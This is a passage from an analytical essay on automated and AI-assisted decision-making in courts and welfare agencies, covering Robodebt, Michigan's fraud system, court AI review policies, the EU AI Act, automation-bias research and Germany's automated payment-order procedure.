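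The department wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily, an average of about $2,000 each. Giving up one debt therefore cost it about $2,000, while losing a public appeal could have ended the scheme. Any organisation that brings thousands of similar claims has the same incentive to concede its weakest cases quietly. For example, a debt buyer has this incentive when it drops a lawsuit because the defendant turns up with a lawyer.

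First-stage rulings also did not bind other tribunal members. The department justified carrying on by pointing out that members disagreed, but it did not tell later members about Carney's decision or its own choice not to appeal. The Commission found that this breached the government's duty to help the tribunal reach correct decisions. The head of the department's appeals branch had never read Carney's ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), and said staff could not read every decision. The department's most senior official, who had a legal duty to take relevant rulings into account, did not hear about them.

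In Robodebt, the department had no system for finding important rulings, so one could go unnoticed among 13,000 others without anyone lying. That makes the case relevant to ordinary faults, even though the Commission found dishonesty and collusion by officials who wanted to protect the scheme. Honest officials would probably have acted sooner.

The tribunal shares some responsibility. It had all 431 decisions in its files, and the Commission counted it among the institutional checks that failed to hinder the scheme. Its members were deciding individual appeals, and nobody there was assigned to tally the results across cases.

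Lawsuits in the Federal Court finally forced a change. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt five days later. The Commission concluded that the government was trying to avoid a judgment on averaging, and that it did the same when Deanna Amato sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General advised that the method was unlawful. The department stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme has since cost the government more than $2.4 billion. That is about three times what the government wrongly collected.

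### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to look for fraud in benefit claims. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That percentage applies only to the reviewed cases, and estimates of the total vary. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a minimum of 20,000, while Bridge Michigan reports 40,000 people with valid claims.

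Open Minds reports that only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld. But the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given proper notice to the people it accused, so many could not appeal in time.

The share *a* is the proportion of wrongly accused people who appeal multiplied by the proportion of those appeals that succeed. Suppose 10% appeal and 92% of them win, so *a* is 9.2%. A perfect tribunal would raise it only to 10%, because the other 90% never appeal. Better notices that doubled the number of appeals would raise it to 18.4%.

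Compensation took much longer. In 2015 people whose money the state had seized brought a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 on whether they had sued in time, and in July 2022 it held that they could claim damages for a breach of the state constitution's due process clause. That October the Michigan Attorney General (2022) announced a $20 million settlement. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the wait at nearly nine years.

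### Should fairness be managed or argued case by case?

Jerry Mashaw, who warned against judging procedure by accuracy alone, also doubted that appeals could make a mass programme fair. He studied Social Security disability benefits, the programme that had cut off George Eldridge, and set out his argument in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974). As Daw and colleagues summarise it, burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's mistakes. Fairness, accuracy and timeliness depend on the whole system, so the agency has to monitor its decisions continuously and remove the causes of error. *Holmes v. Knodell*, the ruling about Missouri's call centres, is a rare example of a judge treating a system's performance as a question of due process.

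Caputo proposes a version of this idea for AI. Courts would give more weight to an agency's decisions if the agency had audited its AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit can cover many decisions, so the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

Robodebt supports Mashaw, since no realistic number of appeals would have reached most of the victims. But even if a program is right 99% of the time, someone in the other 1% still needs to be able to say that she was studying that term and earned nothing. The people in the 99% are owed a hearing too. Robodebt's income averaging itself used a statistic in place of facts about a person.

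Error rates can also be measured wrongly. The department defended the scheme with figures showing that about 80% of its first letters had ended in a debt, and critics called this a 20% error rate. Both readings were too generous to the scheme, because averaging had produced many of those debts. A wrong method will look accurate if the test counts the method's own output as correct. The 95% finding from 2014 was a much better measurement, but the department went ahead with the scheme anyway.

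A court therefore needs individual hearings to find out what a program gets wrong, and someone with authority over the program to fix the other cases. Carney needed only one person's appeal to identify the legal fault in Robodebt, but there was no way to make the department apply his finding to everybody else.

### Reporting a pattern

The easiest remedy is a duty to report recurring problems. Suppose a tribunal normally overturns 30% of decisions. Ten reversals in a row would happen by chance about six times in a million (0.3¹⁰), so even a short run is a good reason to investigate. But the registry has to record why each appeal succeeded, or nobody will see that the ten cases have the same cause.

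Parliament can require a tribunal to report systemic problems, as Australia's has done. The president of the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024, must inform ministers and agencies of systemic problems in its caseload. The tribunal's annual report must summarise what it did to find and report them. The president can also refer a problem to the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body that the government had stopped funding in 2015, the year Robodebt began.

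Outside bodies have used similar powers. Michigan's auditor reported the defective fraud notices in 2016. Australia's Ombudsman published two reports in 2023 on income apportionment, a related practice of dividing pay between two benefit fortnights when a pay period overlaps both. Such reports put pressure on an agency, but the agency still decides how to respond.

### Lead cases and published rulings

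A lead case settles a question that many cases share. The new tribunal's president can send a lead case to a panel of two or three members, including the president or a deputy. The agency must take part, and other members must consider the panel's decision when they decide similar cases. Kyrou believes these powers would have forced a decision on Robodebt by March 2017.

That may be optimistic. Kyrou accepts that an agency could avoid a ruling by offering the claimant a good settlement, much as the department recalculated Masterton's debt, though the president could still alert ministers and the Council. Parliament also restricted access to the panel in social security cases. The Administrative Review Council's *Social Security Issues Paper* asked in 2025 whether those limits were appropriate, and noted that the department still doesn't usually take part in first-stage reviews.

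An agency can choose its own lead cases. The Australian Taxation Office has long had a formal test-case programme, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) cites as a model. A class action makes it harder for an agency to avoid a ruling, because paying off one claimant does not end the case and a judge must approve any settlement. Lawyers for Robodebt victims filed one, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, in November 2019, on the day the government announced the end of averaging.

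If Carney's ruling had been published, the next claimant could have quoted it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the new tribunal publish first-stage social security decisions with significant legal or policy implications, and the tribunal must now publish any decision that its president considers significant for either reason. The tribunal can remove names before publishing, so privacy is a weak reason for keeping the reasoning secret.

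An agency may still disregard a published ruling. In August 2024 the old tribunal issued a decision, *FTXB*, that cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating debts affected by income apportionment. In October the department said publicly that it would follow its own interpretation of the law. This is better than what happened under Robodebt, because claimants and their lawyers know about the disagreement and can take it to a court, whose judgment the department would have to obey.

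### Suspending the tool

Of these remedies, only suspension stops *N* from growing. A tribunal that reviews one decision at a time generally cannot order a suspension, but the agency or its minister can. A court can also forbid an unlawful practice if someone brings the right kind of lawsuit.

The Australian department partly suspended averaging from February to August 2017, for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished the review. The minister also added a manual step before any calculation by averaging. The department then resumed averaging and, from mid-2017, used it for 52% to 66% of debts. A pause achieves little if the agency uses it to improve the screens and letters without asking whether the rule is lawful.

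Courts have more control over their own software, because court administrators can switch it off. The Texas court that restricted its filing software to business hours did not need a lawsuit or a new law. A court could decide in advance when to suspend its software, such as after two confirmed errors with the same cause, so that staff do not have to argue about it while orders are going out.

### Reopening every affected case

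Stopping the program does nothing for people it has already harmed. In 2020 the Australian government decided to reduce to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records, and nobody had to apply. Some people who had been overpaid were also let off, but the alternative was to recalculate hundreds of thousands of debts from old payslips while people waited.

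The government could do this on its own because it was the creditor. A court that discovers a fault in its default judgments cannot simply cancel them, because each winning creditor is also entitled to a hearing. It could pause collection in all the affected cases, notify both sides, decide the common question once and then deal with any individual objections. Rule 60 gives American federal courts no standard procedure for this.

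Massachusetts corrected this kind of fault in criminal cases after a state laboratory chemist, Annie Dookhan, admitted falsifying drug tests. In *Bridgeman v. District Attorney* (2017), the state's highest court ordered prosecutors to identify the cases they would not or could not try again, but refused to dismiss all the convictions at once. Prosecutors gave up more than 21,000 cases, which the court dismissed without waiting for each defendant to ask. The court used its general power to supervise the state's courts, which an ordinary trial judge does not have.

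To correct a repeated fault, a court has to know which cases it affected. If the court records which version of a program produced or altered each document, a clerk can list those cases quickly. Otherwise, someone has to check every file individually.

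## Is it enough to require that a person reviews every output?

Reopening thousands of cases is slow and expensive, so most court policies on AI are meant to stop errors earlier by requiring a person to check a program's output before anyone relies on it. The policies differ on which outputs need a check and how thorough it must be. Few set aside time for these checks or provide a way to test whether they work.

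### What court policies ask of reviewers

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025. It has not published the text, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The guidance cautions against delegating decisions to AI, recommends that users "review and independently verify" all AI output, and reminds them that they are accountable for the result.

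These are recommendations, and practice varies between judges' chambers. In the December 2025 survey by Jaitley and colleagues, 20.4% of judges prohibited AI in chambers, 17.6% discouraged it, and 24.1% had no official policy. Court administrators had not offered AI training to 45.5% of the judges, although three-quarters of those who were offered it attended.

The 24-member task force behind the guidance had identified more than 60 issues and made 30 recommendations by September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article that relays a Reuters report. Its chairman, Judge Sidney Thomas, expected further proposals within a year. Three federal appeal courts already use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against their formatting and procedural rules. Judge Jeffrey Sutton explained that the software prompts clerks to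 ask for a corrected filing and doesn't reject the appeal, so a false alarm makes extra work for the litigant but doesn't end the case. Officials are "inching toward mothballing" a separate effort to write binding rules for AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

State courts have more detailed advice in the Thomson Reuters Institute/National Center for State Courts AI Policy Consortium's *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025), which sorts uses by risk:

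- Minimal risk covers tasks such as retrieving data from routine filings, and needs a "human-on-the-loop" who supervises the output in general.
- Moderate risk covers legal research and drafting an opinion, and needs a "human-in-the-loop" who verifies the citations and the quality of each output.
- High risk covers uses that may affect a person's rights, such as predicting reoffending, and needs meaningful human review, revision and a human decision.
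- Unacceptable risk covers automating decisions about life and death, family relations, incarceration, health or housing, which courts should not do at all.

The categories are a sensible rough guide, but they are inconsistent. A draft opinion may affect a person's rights, yet it counts as moderate risk. Data retrieval counts as minimal risk, although a wrong entry in a warrant database can put someone in jail. The guide's checklist includes whether users personally verify *all* AI content before using it in court work, which is a much stricter standard than general supervision.

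In July 2025, the local courts of Washington, D.C., adopted a policy that requires training and makes each user responsible for checking accuracy. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) reports that the accompanying guide for support staff permits the use of AI to assess the risk of reoffending, which the consortium classifies as a high-risk use.

Brazil has gone further by making its rules binding. Resolution 615, which the National Justice Council adopted in March 2025, bans courts from using AI systems whose results a person cannot review. Judges may use generative AI as an aid, but they must verify and revise its output and remain fully responsible for the decision. They can choose whether to mention the AI in the ruling, but the court's internal system must automatically record its use so that auditors can later find the decisions it helped to write. That record would make it much easier to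 trace a repeated fault.

### Which court tools does the EU AI Act cover?

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The relevant entry, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers AI meant to help courts research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a particular case. According to the Act's *Recital 61*, the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity", and systems for purely ancillary administrative tasks are not high-risk. The table gives examples from the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

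| What the tool does | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or part of one | Yes | It helps to interpret facts and apply the law |
| Drafts small-claims decisions or undisputed payment orders | Yes | It is close to the decision and influences it |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts of a case | Yes | It suggests how the law applies |
| Sorts new claims by type | No, unless it also assesses whether a claim is admissible | It does a narrow or preparatory task |
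| Extracts the names and roles of parties for a summons | No | It does a narrow procedural task |
| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file to find gaps | No | It improves work that a person has already done |
| Transcribes hearings | No | It makes a technical record |
| Assigns cases by workload and specialism | No | It does ancillary administrative work |
| Searches evidence and builds a chronology | No | It organises material without evaluating it |

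Most registry work is therefore exempt. The Commission accepts that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights, but it classifies a tool by its intended purpose rather than by the harm its mistakes could do. An evidence search tool that failed to show a judge the claimant's medical report would fall outside the Act's review duties, even though probably nobody would notice the omission.

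A court cannot avoid the high-risk classification for an AI system by having a judge sign off on its outputs. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not change a system's classification, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. Human oversight is only one of the requirements a high-risk system must meet.

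Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and decide not to use it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its errors. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so it does not require a second reviewer for a draft judgment.

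None of this applies to courts yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the start date for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that awareness of automation bias will do much to prevent it. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, they argue that the Act focuses on AI providers and neglects other causes of the bias, such as a tool's design and the setting in which people use it. A provider can warn users about over-reliance, but it can't give a court clerk more than four minutes to review each file.

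### Second readers and printed cases

Both federal judges who withdrew AI-assisted rulings in July 2025 adopted rules stricter than the national guidance. Judge Julien Neals replaced his spoken ban on generative AI with what he calls a "written unequivocal policy" for all clerks and interns, as quoted in FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that he also introduced several levels of opinion review.

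Other judges think a ban is a mistake. Magistrate Judge Allison Goddard of California told Bloomberg Government (*Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, 2025) that students now arrive in chambers having learned to write with AI and may assume they can use it there. A ban is also hard to define. For example, Judge Henry Wingate mentions in a footnote to his letter that his citation-checking software contains AI.

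Wingate instead added more checks. A second law clerk must now independently review every draft opinion, order and memorandum before he sees it, and staff must print every cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach the printouts to the final draft.

Printing the cases is a good safeguard against invented ones, because nobody can print a decision that does not exist. It works even when the clerk is tired or trusts the draft. But it would not have caught the invented plaintiffs, the false quotations from the statute or the four witnesses in his original order. To catch those errors, the second clerk would need to check the draft against the complaint, the statute and the docket.

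The second review also does not address the immediate cause of the mistake. The draft was docketed without going through the existing levels of review, and it could have bypassed another in the same way. A filing system that blocked every order until the judge released it would address the cause directly, and releasing an order would take the judge a few seconds.

Neither judge has published how long the new checks take, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose an opinion cites 25 cases, printing takes two minutes a case, the second clerk reads the opinion in an hour, and checking whether each case supports the point takes five minutes. The checks would then take 50 + 60 + 125 = 235 minutes, or nearly four hours. For 200 opinions a year, that is about 780 hours. Another 1,000 short orders at ten minutes each would add about 170 hours. The total would be almost half of one clerk's working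 year of 2,000 hours, in chambers that may have only two or three clerks.

If one opinion in 100 contains a serious error and the second clerk always finds it, finding each error takes about 390 hours. That may be worthwhile for an injunction that binds a whole state, but it would be hard to defend for a routine scheduling order.

AI could free up the time for these checks. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas took ten months to produce a 130-page ruling by traditional methods, then had an AI tool draft findings from the same public documents. He told Bloomberg Government that a checked AI draft could have been ready in two months. If he is even roughly right, four hours of checking would use little of the time saved. However, this was a single case, and Rodriguez already knew the right findings when he read the draft, which makes checking much easier.

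### Do people notice a machine's mistakes?

Checking is also tedious when the machine is usually right, because the reviewer spends nearly all of the time confirming things that are true. A spokesperson for Perplexity, the company whose tool Wingate's clerk had used, told FedScoop that its answers were 1.84% inaccurate that day. It is unclear from the statement what the company counts as an answer. If the figure applied to single factual statements, a clerk would check about 54 of them for each error found. An order with 30 such statements would still have a 43% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.9816³⁰), so someone does need to check.

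Experiments show how easily reviewers make mistakes in these conditions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the doctors given sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the three altered cases, accuracy on those was about 62%. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so training alone is not enough to prevent these mistakes.

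Experience helps reviewers somewhat in resisting wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans and showed them a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced groups both classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the most experienced group classified 46% correctly and the least experienced 20%. Many law clerks are recent graduates, so a second clerk may perform more like the least experienced radiologists.

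Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the kind of warning intended under Article 14. The Wisconsin Supreme Court lets judges see a computer's prediction of reoffending only with a list of cautions about its limits. In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021), 878 people with jury experience considered fifty past cases. The cautions changed their risk estimates and their confidence but not their bail decisions, which suggests that people can be aware of a tool's weaknesses and still decide as they would have without the warning. Plainer wording made no real difference.

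In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025), 28 pathology specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon an estimate that had been right. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. A clerk who starts from a finished draft probably suffers more from time pressure because the clerk, unlike these specialists, has no earlier view to defend.

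Explanations can make reviewers more likely to accept an automated tool's errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people answer questions, some from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People were more likely to accept the system's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong.

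But explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task unaided. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports this result from five experiments in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. This fits the Los Angeles default-judgment experiment, in which an assistant that cited the relevant passages made law students both faster and more accurate. A reviewer can check a debt claim more easily with a link to the page showing the last payment date than with a paragraph explaining why the claim seems valid, which only gives her more to take on trust.

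Not every study finds special deference to machines. In three Dutch experiments with 2,854 participants, many of them civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary trust in any confident adviser. If so, a second clerk may also trust a colleague's draft too much.

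### When people reject good advice

Reviewers can also do harm by overruling a program that was right. Most of the evidence about judges comes from criminal courts, which have long used software to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or reoffend. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research and found that judges often override the tools, which have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

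It is hard to know whether these overrides are wise. A judge may notice something that the program has no data on, such as remorse, or may react to something irrelevant, such as a defendant's manner. The tools are also far from perfect. In studies of six pretrial tools, a tool ranked a randomly chosen person who went on to fail as higher risk than one who did not between 64% and 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

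In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and that most of the overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked and reacted less to striking events.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. A judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in some of about 1,900 cases and not in others. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that the recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that the tool alone would generally have done worse than the judge. Whether an override improves a decision depends on the judge and the tool, so a rule that only gives judges the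 power to override does not ensure better decisions.

A simple model combines the two kinds of mistake. Let *e* be the share of a program's outputs that are wrong, *s* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. After review, the error rate is

*e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f*

Suppose the reviewer corrects 60% of errors but introduces errors into 2% of correct outputs. If the program is wrong 5% of the time, review reduces the error rate to 3.9%. If a better version is wrong 2% of the time, the same review raises the error rate to about 2.8%. With these figures, review stops helping once the program's error rate falls below about 3.2%.

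For invented citations, *f* is close to zero because a clerk who doubts a real case can look it up, so reviewing citations remains useful however good the software becomes. For judgments of character or future behaviour, *f* can be large and hard to measure. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments in many fields and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone, particularly on tasks that involved making a decision.

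### Does a review rule protect people or the tool?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that review rules can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies assume, yet the policies make flawed tools seem safe to use. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German institute ZEW, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

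Robodebt supports Green. The manual step that the minister added in 2017 made an unlawful calculation look more careful without making it lawful.

Green also argues that the rules let the agency and the vendor blame the employee who was supposed to catch an error, even if that employee had hundreds of files and no way to test the program. The American guidance allows this by holding users accountable without guaranteeing them time or staff. The two judges' letters are weaker evidence for his point. Wingate wrote of "a lapse in human oversight" and took action over his clerk's conduct, while Neals blamed an intern. But no court had bought those tools or told anyone to use them, so it was reasonable to look first at the people who used them.

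Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before using it. The public would then review both. This seems fair for a large state system or a vendor that sells the same product to hundreds of courts, but it is demanding for a small county court, which could hardly run its own experiments.

The main reply to Green is that unaided people are not a reliable standard either. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same courthouse granted it to 88%. Chance differences between their cases can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Nobody reviews every human decision for such patterns, and software could make them easier to find.

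Caputo develops the positive side of this reply for government agencies, which reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025. AI could show a reviewing court which assumptions a decision depends on, so judges could test the reasoning and not just confirm that records exist. Each tool would have a dossier recording its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions, and the agency would have to complete a new procedure before relying on a significant update.

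That is a good answer to the claim that human review is the only safeguard, but it depends on honest and competent audits. Software can also be consistently wrong, and a bad program may harm everyone whose case the court handles, not only the people who come before one bad judge.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq, considers the usual grounds for such a right, including accuracy, participation and reason-giving, and finds that none justifies a general right. Machines are sometimes more accurate than people, and a human decision-maker's real reasons can be as hidden as a program's. Huq suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might protect people better.

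Huq's proposal works best where the right answer eventually becomes known. If a program gives each of 100 defendants a 10% risk of missing a hearing, about ten should miss one, and anyone can count how many do. But no later event shows whether a judge was right to believe a tenant over a landlord, or awarded the right damages. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the correctness of a legal opinion is intrinsically hard to measure. Many litigants would also give more weight than Huq does to being heard by a person who has to answer them. His doubts about human review are therefore more convincing for risk scores and routine calculations than for disputed facts.

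### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need time, and the court has to count that time as part of their workload. If a court buys software to save ten minutes a file and leaves reviewers only two minutes to check each one, its review requirement is nominal. The court can find out how long a careful review takes by timing reviewers on files with known errors. It can then limit the number of outputs to what staff can review properly, as the Texas court did in effect when it stopped its filing software from running at weekends.

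The reviewer also needs information that did not come from the program. If a clerk checks an AI draft against an AI summary, the two may agree because both contain the same mistake. The court should give her the original documents and, where possible, ask for her own answer before she sees the program's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested asking for an answer first, along with similar methods, on 199 people. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them least, so a court that chose its tools by staff satisfaction would probably remove them.

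Reviewers need the authority to refuse an output, and some don't have it. For example, a federal clerk who enters default judgments for fixed sums cannot hold up 50 affidavits just because they look suspiciously alike. She would need the power to send such files to a judge, and managers who did not treat every referral as a delay. An intern reviewing a judge's favourite tool may also find it hard to refuse, even if no rule prevents it.

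Finally, the court has to measure how well people review. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the choice between checklists, which require few resources but may miss ineffective oversight, and experiments, which require more but test oversight directly. The consortium's guide for state courts uses a yes-or-no checklist, and a conscientious clerk who missed half of all errors could still answer yes to every question.

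A court can learn more about its reviewers by planting known errors in practice files than by tracking how often they override the program. A clerk who never overrides it may have an excellent program or may not be reading the output. If a clerk finds 14 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could be between about 46% and 88%, so a court needs a hundred or more of them, perhaps spread across several clerks, before it can rely on the figure. It should also include correct but unusual files to see how often reviewers wrongly reject them.

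The federal courts do not yet collect even simpler data. The Administrative Office told the Senate that it knew only "anecdotally" of judges acting on suspected AI errors in filings and did not systematically track these cases nationally.

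## Can an automatic order be fair if a simple objection stops it?

A court can let a program issue orders without staff review and drop any order that the recipient disputes. Such an order is provisional and becomes final only if the recipient does not object within a set time. Germany has handled debt claims this way since 1982 through its order for payment procedure (*Mahnverfahren*).

German courts used to examine whether the facts a creditor stated would justify the claim. Applications kept rising through the 1960s, and a reform in the 1970s abolished that examination so that computers could take over the work. Legal scholars objected, and some creditors did later obtain enforceable orders for claims with no proper legal basis. In 1990 parliament restricted the procedure for consumer loans.

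### From application to enforcement

Suppose a phone company claims €300 from a former customer. It applies to one of 12 central courts, which have covered the whole country since 2009, according to *Die maschinelle Bearbeitung der gerichtlichen Mahnverfahren* (2021), a brochure from the German state justice administrations. The company names the parties, the sum and the court that should hear any dispute. It can usually give the reason for the claim by picking a number from a catalogue of standard claims. It sends no evidence, and the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order* confirms that the court does not examine whether the claim is justified. There is no upper limit on the sum.

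Under Section 689 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a machine may process the application and should do so by the next business day. *The German order for payment procedure (Mahnverfahren)*, by Šijanski and Barber, describes how the program checks whether the form is complete, whether the court has jurisdiction, whether the claim is for a sum in euros and whether the interest exceeds the legal limit. If the creditor can correct a defect, the program sends them a letter with a reply form. It passes applications with unusually large sums or serious inconsistencies to a *Rechtspfleger*, a court officer with legal training who is not a judge. A false claim for an ordinary amount can pass all these checks.

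The customer receives the order by post in a yellow envelope marked with the delivery date, as the charity Caritas explains in *Gerichtliches Mahnverfahren*. The order includes a warning that the court has not checked the debt and a form for objecting. According to the federal government's Bundesportal, recipients must work out for themselves whether they owe the money.

She has two weeks to object and does not have to give a reason. She can use the form, write a letter or tell a court officer in person, and she can dispute just part of the sum, according to Gemeinde Sexau's *Widerspruch gegen einen Mahnbescheid einlegen*, a municipal guide. A late objection still counts if the court has not issued the next order. Once she objects, the company cannot enforce the claim. Either side can ask to move the case to an ordinary court, which then gives the company two weeks to set out its grounds.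 If the company has no grounds, it can let the matter drop.

If she does nothing, the company can apply for an enforcement order. It has to declare any payments it has received, but again it does not have to prove anything. The enforcement order has the effect of a default judgment, and the company can use it to garnish her wages or bank account straight away. She has another two weeks to object before the order becomes binding. An objection automatically sends the case to an ordinary court, but it does not stop the collection by itself, so she must also ask a judge to suspend it.

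### How many people object?

The courts in North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, handled 1.8 million payment-order cases in 2025, according to the state justice ministry's table *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (JM NRW, 2026). Its companion table, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Zivilprozesssachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (JM NRW, 2026), lists about 212,000 new civil lawsuits in the local courts. Payment-order cases also far outnumber new civil lawsuits in two other states, according to their official gazettes, the *Justiz-Ministerial-Blatt für das Land Hessen* (Hessisches Ministerium der Justiz und für den Rechtsstaat, 2026) and the *Übersicht über ausgewählte Geschäfte in der Justiz im Jahr 2024* (Justizblatt Rheinland-Pfalz, 2025).

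| State | Year | Payment-order cases | New local-court civil lawsuits | Payment orders per lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 2025 | 1,802,138 | 211,809 | 8.5 |
| Hesse | 2025 | 614,987 | 76,891 | 8.0 |
| Rhineland-Palatinate | 2024 | 447,411 | 34,346 | 13.0 |

State totals depend partly on where large creditors have their offices, because the creditor's address usually decides which court handles the application. *Überschuldungsindex 2025*, an annual report on household debt (Mantseris, 2025), shows that the national number of cases rose in 2024 for the second year running but stayed below six million. In 2003 it was nearly 9.5 million.

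Most applications come from businesses and their representatives. Private individuals filed around 15,000 of the roughly 337,000 applications in Baden-Württemberg in 2023, according to the Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024).

These statistics don't count objections, but they do limit what the objection rate could be. According to the same report, the Stuttgart court has processed about 30 million cases since 1982 and issued more than 20 million enforcement orders, on average 42 days after the application. An objection to the whole claim blocks the enforcement order, so at most a third of cases can have ended in such an objection. The true share must be lower, because that third also includes cases where the debtor paid or the letter never arrived.

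Bavarian court figures allow a rough estimate of the lower limit. The state's official gazette site, Verkündungsplattform Bayern, lists 27,147 civil cases that started as payment orders and that local courts finished in 2025, about 24% of all civil cases those courts finished that year. If that share holds in the three states in the table, between 2% and 3% of their payment orders turn into local-court lawsuits. This estimate leaves out larger claims, which go to higher courts, and cases in which the creditor gave up after an objection.

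The extra volume does not seem to have brought more disputes. Between 2019 and 2025, payment-order cases in North Rhine-Westphalia rose by 18% while ordinary local-court lawsuits fell by 14%. This shows that creditors can send more claims through an automated court without the number of ordinary lawsuits rising. It doesn't prove that people object less often, because lawsuits have many other causes.

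### The debtor as error detector

The German court no longer checks whether the debt exists and leaves that to the person who receives the order. A good argument for this is that the customer knows whether she cancelled her contract or paid the last bill, which a court officer can't tell from the company's form alone. If she can stop the order by ticking a box, the check takes her a minute and costs the public almost nothing.

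The weakness is that an error disappears only if the letter arrives and she acts on it. Let *e* be the share of orders that are wrong, *s* the share of those that reach the debtor, and *q* the share of wrongly charged debtors who object once reached. The share of all orders that stay wrong is

*e(1 − sq)*

If 5% of orders are wrong, 90% of those reach the debtor, and 30% of those debtors object, then 0.05 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.3) = 3.65% of all orders stay wrong. These rates are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. At North Rhine-Westphalia's volume, about 66,000 orders a year would stay wrong.

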